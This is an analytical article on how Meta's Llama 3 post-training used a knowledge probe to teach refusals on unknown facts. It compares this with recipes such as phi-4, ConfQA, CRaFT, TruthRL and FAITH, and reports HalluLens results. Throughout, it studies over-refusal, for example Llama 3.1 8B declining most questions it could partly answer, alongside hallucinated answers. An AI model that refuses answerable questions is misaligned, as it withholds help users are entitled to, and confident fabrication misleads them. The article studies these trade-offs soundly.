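In each of the six rounds of post-training, Meta sampled synthetic data from its latest models. Its launch post also says it repeatedly improved its synthetic data across all capabilities. Meta may therefore have run the probe more than once, though neither document says so.

Scialom told Latent Space that the team started Llama 3's post-training with responses from Llama 2, and that there were almost no human-written answers. Meta had pretrained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens, about an eighth as many as Llama 3, so Llama 2 had presumably learned fewer facts. Any made-up answers in its responses would have taught Llama 3 to make up answers too. It isn't clear how much of this data remained in the later rounds.

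Llama 3's knowledge also changed during this work. Meta used a specialised multilingual model to collect annotations until pretraining was complete, so at least some post-training work began before then. Meta also added more recent web text in the later stages of pretraining. An early version of Llama 3 might have failed the probe on questions that the finished model could answer. If Meta kept the early refusals, it would have taught the finished model to over-refuse.

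But discarding them could also cause trouble. Suppose Meta probes Llama 3 in one round, writes a refusal for the question about the builder, and successfully trains on it. When Meta probes the resulting model, the model replies "I don't know" every time. The rule in step 6 then produces no refusal, because the answers are no longer informative. Meta describes SFT as training applied to the pretrained model, which suggests that each round started from that model again. A new round without the old refusal could then bring back the answer "Corran Ironworks". Meta could have avoided this by keeping earlier refusals that were still appropriate, or by always probing a version of Llama 3 that hadn't been trained on any refusals.

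### Filters that could favour a confident answer

Meta put its training data through several automatic filters and doesn't mention exempting the probe's examples. Some of the filters seem likely to reject a short refusal.

For general English, Meta had Llama 3 score each example on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following, and tone or presentation. It also scored examples with its reward model, which it had trained on annotators' preferences. An example counted as high quality if it got full marks from Llama 3 or was in the top quarter of the reward model's scores. A refusal such as "I don't know which firm built the Harlow Street footbridge" doesn't answer the question, so Llama 3 might well give it less than full marks. It could still qualify through the reward model, but it would have to score higher than most of the detailed, helpful responses in the dataset.

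Meta also gave priority to more complex examples. One of its two difficulty measures counted the intentions in a prompt, and a question about who built a bridge has only one. To remove near-duplicates, Meta grouped similar dialogues and ranked each group by quality multiplied by difficulty. Working down the ranking, it kept an example only if it was sufficiently different from those already kept. Meta could therefore have dropped a refusal about one footbridge because a similar but longer dialogue about another scored higher.

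Meta had this kind of problem with code. It initially kept only examples that earlier versions of Llama 3 gave full marks for correctness and style. This removed too many difficult prompts and lowered benchmark scores, so Meta revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. If a filter had removed refusals instead, the loss would have been hard to detect from benchmark scores, because most of the tests Meta used give no credit for "I don't know".

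Rejection sampling could have added examples that counteracted the refusal examples. The reward model chose the responses, and Meta doesn't mention giving it a source text to check the facts against. If Llama 3 gave several plausible wrong answers and one refusal, the reward model might choose one of the wrong answers.

According to Kang and colleagues, SFT teaches a model to respond to unfamiliar questions with the same mix of responses it saw for such questions in training. If, hypothetically, the data contained 10,000 refusals from the probe and 40,000 confident answers to other questions that Llama 3 couldn't answer, only 20% of that mix would be refusals, though a model might learn to treat the two sets differently if the questions looked different. So the effect of the probe's data depends on how many answers to unfamiliar questions the rest of the training data contains, which nobody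 outside Meta can count.

### Apologies and refusals of harmless requests

In the early rounds, Meta found that its data contained too many apologies. It identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and balanced the proportion of examples that contained them. Llama 3 wrote the probe's refusals, so any from those rounds may well have begun with "I'm sorry". Meta says that, in general, its cleaning rules removed or modified data. Deleting examples to balance the data could have removed some of these refusals, while rewording them to drop the apology would have kept their meaning.

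Meta was also trying to make Llama 3.1 decline fewer harmless requests. The model card published with the weights, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, covers all three sizes. In a short passage called "Refusals and Tone", Meta says it put great emphasis on refusals of benign prompts and on the tone of refusals, and included borderline prompts in its safety data. The passage is about safety refusals, but a question about a footbridge is also a benign prompt. If a model learned from this data to answer anything harmless, it might become less willing to say "I don't know". Meta reports no test of this, and the model may instead learn to treat the two kinds of refusal separately, since a borderline safety prompt looks quite different from an obscure factual question.

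### When the model can search instead

A model that can search the web has an alternative to refusing. Meta trained Llama 3 to use Brave Search, a search engine, for questions about events after its training data ends and for those that require a particular piece of information from the web. A developer can turn search on or off in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Meta trained the model to use tools only when they were on. Combining this with the aim of the knowledge probe gives four cases:

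| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 can answer reliably | Answer | Answer, usually without searching |
| Llama 3 can't answer reliably | Refuse | Search, then answer from the results |

The knowledge probe supplies examples for the bottom left cell. For the bottom right one, Meta had a model write questions that required a tool, such as questions about events after its cutoff. Llama 3 is unlikely to know about those events because of their dates. It is harder to tell which older facts it lacks. The probe would be a good way to find them, though Meta doesn't mention using it for this. If Llama 3 consistently gave the wrong builder for the footbridge, Meta could have used the question twice, with a refusal when search was off and a search when it was on. If Meta used it only with the refusal, the model might refuse to answer even when it could easily look up the answer.

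To discourage unnecessary searches, Meta also added questions from easy mathematics and question-answering datasets, paired with direct answers, with tools enabled. One of the papers it cites for these datasets introduced TriviaQA. If Meta took the answers from that dataset without checking which of them Llama 3 knew, some of this data would have taught the model to answer from memory when it should have searched. Meta may have checked, since it calls the questions easy, but it doesn't say how it chose them.

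### Whose knowledge Meta probed

The probe's results apply only to the model that answered the questions. If the 405B model has stored the fact that the footbridge opened in 1931 and the 8B model hasn't, a training example with that date would teach the larger model to state what it has stored, but would teach the smaller one to give a definite answer without any basis. Refusals based on the 8B model's errors would teach the 405B model to refuse questions it can answer correctly.

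TriviaQA gives some idea of the size of this mismatch. On a version of the dataset based on Wikipedia, Meta reports that the pretrained 8B model got 77.6% of questions right, the 70B model 89.8% and the 405B model 91.8%. Suppose Meta had probed the 405B model with 1,000 such questions, kept its correct answers, and trained the 8B model on the results. Treating each model's single attempt as a measure of what it knows gives these figures:

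| | Questions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 405B model correct, so the example has an answer | 918 |
| 405B model wrong, so the example has a refusal | 82 |
| 8B model wrong, so it needs a refusal | 224 |
| 8B model wrong, but the example has an answer | At least 142 |

At least 63% of the questions that the 8B model got wrong would be paired with definite answers. By Kang and colleagues' reasoning, the 8B model would learn to guess on unfamiliar questions more often than refuse. The 70B model's score is only two points below the 405B model's, so the effect on it would probably be much smaller. Questions from random web pages are likely to be more obscure than trivia, and the gaps between models could be larger or smaller on them.

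Meta probably probed the 405B model, since "Llama 3" usually means that model in this chapter. Meta says it used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. Scialom told Latent Space that the team collected annotations with the larger model and used them to train the smaller ones, and he credited this for some of their quality. Neither source says whether the smaller models' training data included the factuality examples.

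Meta's results with code show why it might have wanted to share data between models. The 8B and 70B models improved significantly when they trained on code from a larger model, while the 405B model needed an outside check on its own code, like the one the snippet provides for facts. But smaller models may not benefit in the same way from shared facts. A small model can learn a programming technique from a good example and apply it to other problems, but knowing the year a footbridge opened is little help with other questions.

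Meta could have avoided the mismatch without repeating the whole procedure, because only step 3 has to use the model that will be trained on the data. The 405B model could write the questions and grade the answers for all three sizes, while each model generates its own answers. This would take some extra sampling and grading, but would give each model its own set of refusals. Meta doesn't say whether it did this.

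### What Meta's other documents add

In his interview with Latent Space, Scialom discussed the aim of the knowledge probe but didn't mention the probe itself. He described two hypothetical models that each get half the questions on a test right. One answers every question, and the other answers 60% and says that it doesn't know the rest. He would prefer the second, which gives wrong answers to 10% of the questions instead of 50%. He said that evaluations didn't reflect this difference, and that shortly before the release he had suggested that his team report scores with "you don't know" as an extra option.

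One of the hosts observed that pretrained models seem better calibrated than post-trained ones, meaning that their confidence better matches their accuracy. Scialom agreed and said that improving calibration was a goal of post-training. He was also enthusiastic about having a model look up something it didn't know and then train on what it found, so that it kept learning, though this goes against the principle of not adding knowledge. He made clear that this was an idea for future work and that the team had not done it for Llama 3.

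The other documents are less informative. The model card says that Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on public instruction datasets and over 25 million synthetic examples, but mentions no factuality data. The abstract for *Scaling LLMs with Synthetic Data Loops* (Gururangan, 2024), a talk on synthetic data in Llama 3's post-training, mentions adapting models to rare data and teaching them to correct errors, but not hallucination or refusals.

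Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), written for developers who build products with Llama 3.1, doesn't mention the probe either. It treats false information mainly as something to warn users about. Its advice on preparing data covers bias, privacy, security and overfitting, but not whether the model already knows what the data teaches. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that if developers fine-tune Llama 3.1 for too long on facts from their own field that the model doesn't already know, it could hallucinate more and perhaps lose some of what it learned from the refusals.

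Meta released Llama 3.3, a 70B model, in December 2024. The European Open Source AI Index reports that Meta hasn't disclosed or documented the model's fine-tuning data anywhere, and has only given an assurance that it collected the data to high standards. It's therefore unclear whether Meta continued to use the knowledge probe after Llama 3.1.

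## Similar recipes with published measurements

Meta published no comparison of Llama 3 with and without the knowledge probe's data. Other teams have used a model's own answers to decide which questions it should refuse and measured the results, though none copied Meta's six steps. Their recipes differ in where the questions come from, how often the model must be wrong before a question gets a refusal, and how they train the model, so comparing them gives some idea of the effect of each choice.

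### Two forerunners

Two earlier methods recur in this work. Zhang, Diao and colleagues released R-Tuning in November 2023, and Cheng, Sun and colleagues released *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* in January 2024.

*ConfRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Tuning as a method that checks the model's answer to each training question and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to the end of the target. At test time, the developer discards any answer that ends in "I am unsure". The target includes the true answer even when the model got the question wrong, so R-Tuning still trains the model on facts it may not have stored. Later researchers often use the name for a simpler recipe that replaces the whole answer with "I don't know".

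Cheng and colleagues also require the model to be right consistently before its answer goes into the training data. Huang and colleagues, who work at Meta but did not work on the Llama 3 paper, compare Llama 3's refusals to this method, but the two rules treat mixed results differently. Meta writes a refusal if the model is consistently wrong, whereas Cheng and colleagues' rule produces one unless the model is consistently right. With a threshold of at least four correct answers out of five, Cheng and colleagues' rule has an even chance of keeping an answer when the model is right about 69% of the time. Under Meta's rule, the figure is about 13% if "consistently" means that all five answers are wrong.

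### Microsoft's phi-4

Microsoft described its recipe in some detail when it released phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, in December 2024. Its approach resembles Meta's. Microsoft put as much knowledge as possible into the model in pretraining, and used post-training to teach it which questions were too hard for it. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), phi-4 would almost never have admitted ignorance without this post-training, and would have made up a plausible answer if asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player.

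Phi-4's developers took trivia questions from datasets such as TriviaQA and ran the model several times on each to estimate its chance of answering correctly. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a refusal, an altered, unanswerable version of the question, and a refusal for that version.

GPT-4o altered questions by changing a detail, such as a name or a date, while keeping them plausible. For example, a question about when Amelia Earhart crossed the Atlantic might become one about an invented Edgar Greenwood. The knowledge probe has no such step because it draws all its questions from real text. For refusals, GPT-4o was prompted to imagine it was a model that didn't know the answer. It could offer related information that such a model might have, so the refusals could be more helpful than a bare "I don't know".

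The grading prompt instructed the judge to decide only whether the response matched the answer key, even if the key seemed wrong, and not to solve the question itself. This instruction addresses judges' tendency to override reference answers, which Lee and colleagues later measured. The judge could also return "uncertain".

The results determined the training data as follows:

| phi-4's answers | SFT target | DPO pairs |
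|---|---|---|
| Always right | Correct answer | Correct answer preferred to refusal |
| Mixed, usually right | Correct answer | Correct answer preferred to refusal, and refusal preferred to wrong answer |
| Mixed, usually wrong | Refusal | Both of the above |
| Always wrong | Refusal | Refusal preferred to wrong answer |
| Any answer to an altered question | Refusal | Not stated |

These rules cover the mixed results that Meta leaves unexplained. If phi-4 answered a question correctly 30% of the time, SFT taught it to refuse, but DPO taught it to prefer a correct answer to a refusal and a refusal to a wrong answer. The DPO pairs used only the first five tokens of each response. Abdin and colleagues don't explain why, but the opening words usually show whether a response is a refusal.

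In the second of two rounds of DPO, 43,842 of about 842,000 pairs (about 5%) came from a category that combined unknown questions with safety data. Refusals for unknown questions therefore made up a smaller share.

On SimpleQA, phi-4 attempted fewer and fewer questions over the course of post-training. Abdin and colleagues consider this better behaviour, since phi-4 rarely gets these questions right. But its benchmark score fell. The score was an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In terms of the counts of correct (c), wrong (w) and refused (r) responses, it is

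F1 = 2c / (2c + 2w + r)

phi-4 scored 3.7% after SFT and 3.0% at the end of training, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor, phi-3. A score of 3.0% is compatible with anything from 1.5% to 3% of questions answered correctly, depending on how many the model attempted.

Abdin and colleagues use an invented example to show why they accepted the lower score. A model that always guesses gets 6% right and 94% wrong, which gives an F1 score of 6%. After training, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and refuses the other 94%. Its F1 score falls to 5.6%, even though it makes far fewer errors. If a correct answer scored +1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 0, its total per 100 questions would rise from −88 to 0.

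The *Phi-4 Technical Report* doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal data, since the same training stages included a lot of other data. When asked about a person with a plausible name, phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography, even though the altered questions should have discouraged this.

### ConfQA, trained from Llama 3.1 70B

ConfQA, the training method in *ConfRAG*, uses Llama 3.1 models throughout. Huang and colleagues generated questions from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, each asking for one attribute of one thing. Llama 3.1 70B answered each question once, and the 405B model checked the answer against the database. The training target was the true answer if the 70B model had answered correctly, and "I am unsure about the answer" otherwise.

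The judge marked answers only as correct or incorrect and did not score informativeness. Questions that the model declined to answer were therefore also paired with refusals, whereas Meta's rule would skip them. Because the model answered each question only once, a question it would get right 80% of the time still had a 20% chance of being paired with a refusal.

Huang and colleagues also told the model in the system prompt, during both training and testing, to answer only if it was confident. They trained for one epoch on 3,000 examples, split equally among popular, moderately popular and obscure subjects. They had prepared 27,000 examples but found that training for much longer made the results worse.

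ConfQA started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, which may have already learned from the knowledge probe's data during Meta's post-training. ConfQA's results therefore show what further training can add rather than the effect of the probe itself.

On SimpleQA, the original model without the instruction answered 20.0% of questions correctly, refused 44.1% and got 35.9% wrong. ConfQA with the instruction answered 4.9% correctly, refused 93.1% and got 2.1% wrong. Between the same two setups on DBpedia questions, correct answers fell from 52.0% to 31.5%, refusals rose from 22.0% to 63.3%, and wrong answers fell from 26.0% to 5.2%.

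These comparisons change both the model and the prompt. The table shows the two changes separately for SimpleQA, along with some variations that Huang and colleagues tried. Each cell gives the percentages of correct, refused and wrong answers.

| Training data | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.0 / 44.1 / 35.9 | 16.8 / 48.0 / 35.2 |
| ConfQA | 17.3 / 55.8 / 26.8 | 4.9 / 93.1 / 2.1 |
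| Same questions, answer kept only if four of five attempts are right | 14.4 / 65.0 / 20.6 | 0.6 / 99.1 / 0.2 |
| Same questions, true answers to all | 18.9 / 2.7 / 78.5 | 17.8 / 13.7 / 68.4 |
| ConfQA plus 10,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset | 18.1 / 41.2 / 40.7 | 2.5 / 94.7 / 2.8 |
| ConfQA's rule applied to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 20.4 / 39.9 / 39.8 | 0.6 / 98.8 / 0.5 |

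The instruction alone barely changed the original model's number of errors, training alone reduced it by about a quarter, and the two together reduced it by 94%. Training seems to have taught the model mainly what to do when told to answer only if confident. Meta doesn't mention such an instruction in its description of the knowledge probe, so the column without it probably better shows what Meta's data could do in ordinary use. In that column, the share of attempted questions answered wrongly fell only from 64% to 61%.

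### What ConfQA cost in correct answers

On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, ConfQA with the instruction reduced the original model's wrong answers from about 1,550 to about 90, but its correct answers also fell from about 865 to about 210. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the trained model scores higher when c is above about 0.45, the number of correct answers lost for each wrong answer removed.

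| Test | Correct answers lost (points) | Wrong answers removed (points) | ConfQA is better if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 15.1 | 33.8 | 0.45 |
| IMDb (films) | 12.3 | 16.8 | 0.73 |
| CRAG (mixed questions) | 19.3 | 21.3 | 0.91 |
| DBpedia | 20.5 | 20.8 | 0.99 |

On DBpedia, ConfQA lost almost one correct answer for every error it avoided. It did best on SimpleQA, where the original model was wrong more often than right, so there were more errors to remove.

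The stricter four-out-of-five rule follows Cheng and colleagues. With the instruction, the model trained under this rule answered 17.0% of the DBpedia questions correctly, refused 81.5% and got 1.5% wrong. Compared with ConfQA, it gave up another 14.5 points of correct answers to remove 3.7 points of wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly four times as much harm as a correct one does good. On SimpleQA, the model gave only about 26 correct answers and 9 wrong ones.

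This supports Meta's decision not to require consistently correct answers, if that's how it treated mixed results. But how many correct answers are lost under the stricter rule depends heavily on the prompt. Without the instruction, the rule reduced correct answers on DBpedia from 52.0% to 44.5% and wrong ones from 26.0% to 15.2%.

Refusals do much less harm when a model can search the web, because an unnecessary refusal then usually delays the answer rather than preventing it. Huang and colleagues built a system that searched whenever ConfQA responded that it was unsure. It answered 77.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 78.1% for a system that always searched. On CRAG, it did slightly better than the system that always searched (62.3% against 61.1%) and cut the median response time from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds.

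### What else went into the training data

The row with true answers to every question, the same 3,000 that ConfQA used, is strong evidence for the imitation argument. Without the instruction, the model's refusals fell from 44.1% to 2.7% and its errors more than doubled, to 78.5%, with no gain in correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues saw damage mainly after long training on new facts. Here, one pass through a small dataset removed nearly all of a Llama 3.1 model's tendency to decline these questions.

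In the Tulu 3 row, Huang and colleagues added 10,000 other examples to their 3,000. Without the instruction, the model then made more errors than before any extra training (40.7% compared with 35.9%). With the instruction, it still refused almost everything. The researchers suspect that the two sets taught the model opposite habits. Other data in Meta's much larger fine-tuning mix could likewise have outweighed the knowledge probe's refusals.

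Training on MMLU questions made the model refuse nearly everything when given the instruction, though its behaviour without the instruction stayed close to the original. These questions often require reasoning as well as facts, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks a fact. Huang and colleagues conclude that questions about single facts make better training examples. Meta's probe also asks factual questions, but takes them from running text, where single facts are harder to isolate.

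Using the model's own answer instead of the database's as the target for a known question made much less difference. With the instruction, training on the model's own answers gave 28.5% correct and 5.8% wrong on DBpedia, compared with 31.5% and 5.2% for the database's answers. The small difference is unsurprising, because ConfQA keeps answers only for questions the model got right.

The refusals did little damage to other abilities. Without the instruction, the score on MMLU went from 82.7 to 82.8, and the score on a harder version went from 66.3 to 65.4. However, the model declined 12.6% of requests for biographies, while the original model never declined any.

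Smaller models fared worse. Before ConfQA training, Google's Gemma 3 4B got 19.5% of DBpedia questions right and 76.0% wrong. After training, and with the instruction, it got 6.0% right and 1.8% wrong, and refused the rest.

### Trying to reduce over-refusal

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes two reasons why refusal training makes a model decline questions it could answer. Its method, CRaFT, chooses training examples to address both.

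The first reason is that very similar questions can get opposite targets. A model may know when one footbridge opened but not another, and represent the two questions internally in almost the same way. If one target is a date and the other is a refusal, training pushes the model both to answer and to refuse, and it may end up refusing both questions. Zhu and colleagues measured the similarity of the model's internal representations and found many such pairs.

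The second reason is that fine-tuning changes what a model can answer. To measure this, they briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then tested it again. On MMLU, the model gave the right option a higher probability than before on 69% of the questions where that probability had started below one half. A model trained to refuse such a question could therefore become able to answer it before training ends.

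The figure for TriviaQA is much lower. Of about 42,500 questions that the model usually got wrong, between 12% and 23% improved, depending on how many examples the brief training used. Improvement is easier to detect on multiple-choice questions, since even a small rise in the right option's probability counts. TriviaQA is more like the knowledge probe, so Meta's data probably has this problem to a moderate degree.

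CRaFT discards the questions on which the model improves after the brief training. From the remaining questions that the model usually gets wrong, it assigns refusals to those where the answers vary most. From those the model usually gets right, it keeps the ones with the most consistent answers. In the footbridge examples, CRaFT would favour a refusal for the bridge's length over one for its builder, whereas Meta's rule includes both. If Cheang and colleagues' results apply here, leaving out the builder might do little harm on new questions, but it would lose the chance to correct that error.

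Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, from April 2024, on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, with four refusals for every answer. They tested it on other TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. "Plain refusal tuning" in the table substitutes refusals for the answers to questions the model usually gets wrong, without CRaFT's extra selection.

| | TriviaQA, correct / wrong | TriviaQA, wrong of attempted | Natural Questions, correct / wrong | Natural Questions, wrong of attempted |
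|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 / 33.2 | 33% | 40.3 / 59.7 | 60% |
| Told to admit ignorance, no training | 53.9 / 20.8 | 28% | 31.1 / 38.6 | 55% |
| Plain refusal tuning | 45.4 / 13.2 | 23% | 17.2 / 25.6 | 60% |
| CRaFT | 43.5 / 10.9 | 20% | 19.0 / 27.5 | 59% |

CRaFT gave fewer wrong answers on TriviaQA than plain refusal tuning, but also slightly fewer correct ones. The drop in correct answers was larger on MMLU, from 63.9% under plain tuning to 53.3%, while wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 9.6%. So it isn't clear that CRaFT reduces over-refusal in the ordinary sense.

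Zhu and colleagues base their claim of improvement on a combined score. Write c₀ and w₀ for the original model's correct and wrong answers, and c and w for the trained model's. The score simplifies to

c − w × (c₀ / w₀)

The original model scores zero, and so does a model that randomly replaces some of the original's answers with refusals. On TriviaQA, where the original model gave about two correct answers for each wrong one, each wrong answer subtracts two points. CRaFT scores 21.5 and plain tuning scores 18.8.

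On Natural Questions, CRaFT scores 0.4 and plain tuning −0.1. Plain tuning made the model decline more than half of these questions, but its error rate on the ones it attempted did not change, so the results were no better than if the original model had refused at random. Telling the original model to admit when it didn't know an answer worked better than plain tuning. Kang and colleagues had tested refusals only within one dataset, and this result suggests that changing the dataset can remove much of the benefit. The broad mix of subjects in Meta's pretraining text may have reduced this problem, but nobody has tested that.

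### Rewarding refusals instead of prescribing them

A fixed set of refusals reflects what the model knew when the developer made it. With reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers during training, and the rewards can follow its current behaviour. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. (Zhepei Wei, the lead author, is not the Wei of the SimpleQA paper.)

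For the fixed set, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the target with "I don't know" if none was correct. Of the published rules, this is the closest to a strict reading of Meta's. Even a question the model answers correctly only 0.3% of the time has just a 50% chance or so of getting a refusal, so the refusals should include almost no questions the model partly knows.

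TruthRL itself gives the model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. For each question, the model produces a group of responses, and training compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If a group has two wrong answers and two refusals, the mean reward is −0.5, so the refusals have an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers −1. If a group has two correct answers, one refusal and one wrong answer, the mean is +0.25 and the refusal has a negative advantage. Training therefore favours refusing when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, which gives roughly the 50% threshold for answering.

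Wei and colleagues found that refusals fell almost to zero when the reward was +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' earlier experiment.

The table gives average percentages over four test datasets, with the model answering from memory. Responses that are neither correct nor wrong are refusals.

| Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Wrong of attempted |
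|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1 | 14.8 | 53.1 | 62% |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 75% |
| SFT with refusals (256 samples) | 19.9 | 46.6 | 33.5 | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-way reward | 36.7 | 0.0 | 63.3 | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 48.5 | 20.5 | 40% |

SFT with refusals used a strict rule for choosing refusals, but the model still lost more than a third of its correct answers, so a strict rule doesn't by itself prevent over-refusal. The error rate on the questions it attempted stayed about the same. SFT on true answers also reduced the number of correct answers, so the refusals don't explain the whole loss. The model trained with refusals was wrong less often on the questions it attempted than the one trained on true answers.

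TruthRL refused about as often but kept nearly all the original model's correct answers. It kept fewer with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, where correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% and wrong ones from 61.4% to 12.9%. Still, the results are good evidence that training on the model's own current answers works better than training on a fixed set of refusals, at least for small models. They also suggest that Meta could have reduced over-refusal by following SFT with preference pairs like phi-4's, which reward correct answers and discourage wrong ones.

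Wei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on its own reasoning instead of reference answers. For questions the model never got right, they chose reasoning that ended in "I don't know". On Llama 3.1 8B, 56.8% of answers were wrong after this training, slightly more than before. Training a model on refusals it wrote itself, as Meta also did, therefore does not guarantee success.

### Labelling degrees of uncertainty

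FAITH, a method from Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, doesn't reduce a model's answers to a choice between answering and refusing. It samples six answers to each question, each with a different worked example in the prompt, and sorts the question into one of four classes. The footbridge questions from Step 6 happen to cover all four:

| Right at least once? | Do the answers agree? | Example | Points for the class |
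|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | When did the bridge open? | +2 |
| Yes | No | Who designed it? | +1 |
| No | Yes | Which firm built it? | −1 |
| No | No | How long is it? | −2 |

FAITH describes the question's class in the prompt, for example that the model has the knowledge but doesn't express it honestly. It trains the model to give the reference answer even if the model never got the question right, so these examples contain no refusals. A second model learns to predict the class of new questions, so there is no need to sample six answers for each one.

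Dong and colleagues chose six samples because a model that answers correctly half the time has only a 1.6% chance of failing six times in a row, well under their limit of 5%. Five samples would also have met that limit. Using 12 samples instead of six raised their average truthfulness measure only slightly, from 45.7% to 48.8%, before the system used any search.

Under that measure, a response is truthful if the model correctly answers a question it knows or refuses one it doesn't. For Llama 3 8B, the full method with search scored 45.7% over three datasets, compared with 38.2% for ordinary SFT. Most of the gain came from SFT with the classes in the prompt, which reached 44.5% without reinforcement learning or search.

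The reinforcement learning step adds one point for a correct answer to the points in the table, which depend on the question's class, not on the response. A refusal and a wrong answer to the same question therefore get the same reward, so the formula doesn't favor refusing over guessing. Dong and colleagues report small gains from this step, but they don't report wrong answers and refusals separately. FAITH is better evidence that a description of uncertainty in the prompt helps a model express what it knows than that it helps the model decline questions it can't answer.

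### The recipes side by side

The teams below used different models and tests, so the sizes of their measured effects aren't directly comparable. An arrow shows the change from the original model unless otherwise noted.

| Recipe | Question source | When a question gets a refusal | Training | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's knowledge probe | Pretraining snippets | Answers consistently informative and wrong | Probably SFT | Not published |
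| phi-4 | Trivia datasets and unanswerable variants | Usually wrong, or the question is unanswerable | SFT and DPO | Attempted fewer SimpleQA questions as training went on |
| ConfQA, with instruction | DBpedia | Single answer not correct | SFT | SimpleQA: correct 20.0% → 4.9%, wrong 35.9% → 2.1% |
| ConfQA's questions with a consistency rule, with instruction | DBpedia | Fewer than four of five answers correct | SFT | SimpleQA: correct 20.0% → 0.6%, wrong 35.9% → 0.2% |
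| CRaFT | TriviaQA | Usually wrong, answers vary, and brief training doesn't help | SFT | TriviaQA: correct 66.8% → 43.5%, wrong 33.2% → 10.9% |
| Refusal baseline in *TruthRL* | Question-answering data | None of 256 answers correct | SFT | Four datasets: correct 32.1% → 19.9%, wrong 53.1% → 33.5% |
| TruthRL | Question-answering data | No fixed rule; refusals score between correct and wrong answers | Reinforcement learning | Four datasets: correct 32.1% → 31.0%, wrong 53.1% → 20.5% |
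| FAITH | TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions | No refusal targets; the prompt states the model's uncertainty | SFT and reinforcement learning, plus search | Truthfulness 45.7%, against 38.2% for ordinary SFT |

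## How Llama 3.1 models behave on questions they cannot answer

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no test of how the models respond to questions about facts they lack, but several groups, including later teams at Meta, have since run such tests. They mostly tested the instruct models, which have been through all of Meta's post-training. Their results show how Llama 3.1 models behave, but not how much of that behaviour comes from the knowledge probe.

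### Short questions from Wikipedia

PreciseWikiQA, part of *HalluLens*, is the test most like the probe. It draws on 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked as good quality. Bang and colleagues sort the pages into ten levels by how central each is in Wikipedia, a rough guide to how often its subject comes up in training data. They take 500 pages from each level, pick a random section from each page, and have a model write a question about it. A model then answers the question from the section to produce the reference answer. They generate new questions for each evaluation so developers can't train on them. In a sample they checked, 97.2% of the reference answers were correct.

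The tested model gets only the question. Llama 3.1 70B then judges whether the model refused and, if not, whether its answer was right. These judgments were accurate about 97% of the time for refusals and 96% for correctness.

The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. "Wrong, of attempted" is Bang and colleagues' hallucination rate, which counts an answer as wrong if the judge can't verify it. "Wrong, of all" and "Correct minus wrong" are calculated from the other columns. "Correct minus wrong" is a model's score per 100 questions if a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one.

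| Model | Refused | Correct | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 48.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0 | 30.1 | 17.9 | 37.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 31.6 | 11.6 | 26.8 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 50.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 17.3 | 74.9 | 81.2 | −57.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.9 | 12.7 | 73.4 | 85.2 | −60.7 |
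| Gemma 2 27B | 19.2 | 25.6 | 55.2 | 68.3 | −29.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6 | 17.7 | 18.7 | 51.3 | −0.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 19.0 | 24.4 | 56.2 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 9.3 |

Of the 13 models tested, Llama 3.1 405B was wrong least often when it answered. It also refused more than half the questions, while GPT-4o refused almost none and answered 21 more of every 100 questions correctly. GPT-4o would score higher than the 405B model if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.66 points.

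The 8B model refused five questions in six and still got nearly half of the rest wrong. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, it scored barely better than a model that refuses everything. The test doesn't measure over-refusal directly, but the 8B model also seems to have refused many questions it could have answered correctly. Mistral 7B, which attempted nearly every question, got twice as many right, and there is little reason to think it knows more than Llama 3.1 8B.

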